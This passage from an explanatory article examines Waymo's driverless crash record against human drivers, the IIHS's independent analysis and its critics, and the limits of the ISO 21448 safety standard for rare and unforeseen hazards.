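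Noticing a problem is also only useful if the car acts on it. The Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. When a car asks remote staff for help, they need enough time and the right view to answer. Koopman asks whether they would know that something might be under the tyres, or that the car had passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

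Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The middle columns below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
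| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

The company counts its crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city.

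People also fail to report many crashes. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes involving human drivers, and raises the human crash rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, rather than 82.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) used a different method to reach its figure of 68 percent fewer crashes. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers removed duplicates and incidents off public roads, then kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent below the human rate.

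The overall difference varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relied on the company's crash reports and mileage. It could not calculate a rate for Zoox or other companies because they don't publish their driverless miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo supports stronger reporting rules.

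Liu told Zipper that he didn't have enough information to say whether Waymo's cars were safer than people. He wanted raw data and controlled experiments, and noted that the cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's use of local, non-freeway benchmarks addresses much of his concern about speed, but not the lack of controlled experiments. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that outsiders could repeat much of the analysis with public data, though few have done so.

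Koopman pointed to Waymo's empty cars. About half of the company's mileage in California is without passengers, which probably explains some of the difference in injuries, since an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent. The reduction for pedestrians is even larger, with 7 injury crashes compared with an expected 93.

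The evidence about deaths is much weaker. By early 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. The Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman compared this with one death per 80 million miles for American drivers, a rate that would produce about 1.6 deaths over the same distance. Waymo's observed rate is higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

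The case for Waymo on injuries is strong for the city streets and weather in which its cars have driven. Waymo's own results closely match those of IIHS, and the main objections would reduce its advantage but not remove it.

### A good average and repeated failures

Some of the failures can't affect Waymo's comparison. It leaves out freeways, so a car that drives between cones into a closed freeway lane doesn't count, even if it crashes there. Waymo also acknowledges that its five areas have no appreciable snowfall. And a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count.

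Even when a failure does count, a large fleet can hide it. Suppose 1 mile in 1,000 involves some rare condition in which the car has 50 times the average human crash rate, while everywhere else it has 82 percent fewer crashes than people. Its rate relative to human drivers is then

0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.23

The overall reduction falls only from 82 to 77 percent, although the car is very dangerous in that condition.

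The cars and human drivers also make different mistakes. People sometimes drive drunk or look at their phones, which Waymo's software doesn't do. The largest gain is at junctions, where there were 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. Such gains can easily outweigh a new kind of error that people rarely make. The improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because even a carefully driven car can do little about the driver behind.

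An average also doesn't show when failures happen together. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that if 98 percent of cars respond correctly to dark traffic lights, a fleet of 1,000 still has 20 in trouble at the same time.

### What ISO 21448 requires, and its limits

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when every part is working as designed. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images. Volvo's kangaroo problem is a typical SOTIF hazard, because the camera and computer worked properly but the method of estimating distance relied on the animal's feet being on the ground.

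The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the design. One scheme in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) groups them into the environment, the road, communication and interference, other road users, and the car's own behaviour. For each known hazard, engineers improve the design or restrict where the car operates, then test it again.

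Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of are the hardest part. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that engineers have to assess known risks explicitly, but use statistical testing to show that unknown risks are sufficiently low. They also have to consider how conditions combine. Suppose heavy rain affects 1 trip in 100 and dark traffic lights affect 1 in 1,000. If they were independent, both would occur on 1 trip in 100,000. But if rainstorms cause half of the power cuts that darken the lights, both occur on 1 trip in 2,000, which is 50 times as often.

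Statistical testing again raises the problem of how many miles cars must drive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough of them may cost more than any company can afford. A car might then appear safe enough on all the available evidence when it is not. The standard also includes monitoring after release, which can catch hazards that testing missed, but only after cars have encountered them on public roads.

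In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue more broadly that the industry's safety standards concentrate on hazards engineers have identified and still carry assumptions from cars with a human driver. A human driver handles whatever the engineers left out. Without one, the company becomes responsible for those situations too, and following the standard can't guarantee that its list of hazards is complete.

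Monitoring works best when the company treats harmless events as warnings. A car that drives through shallow water without trouble has still shown that it will enter water of unknown depth. If engineers record only the car that gets stuck, they have one case to learn from and may already have missed several earlier ones.
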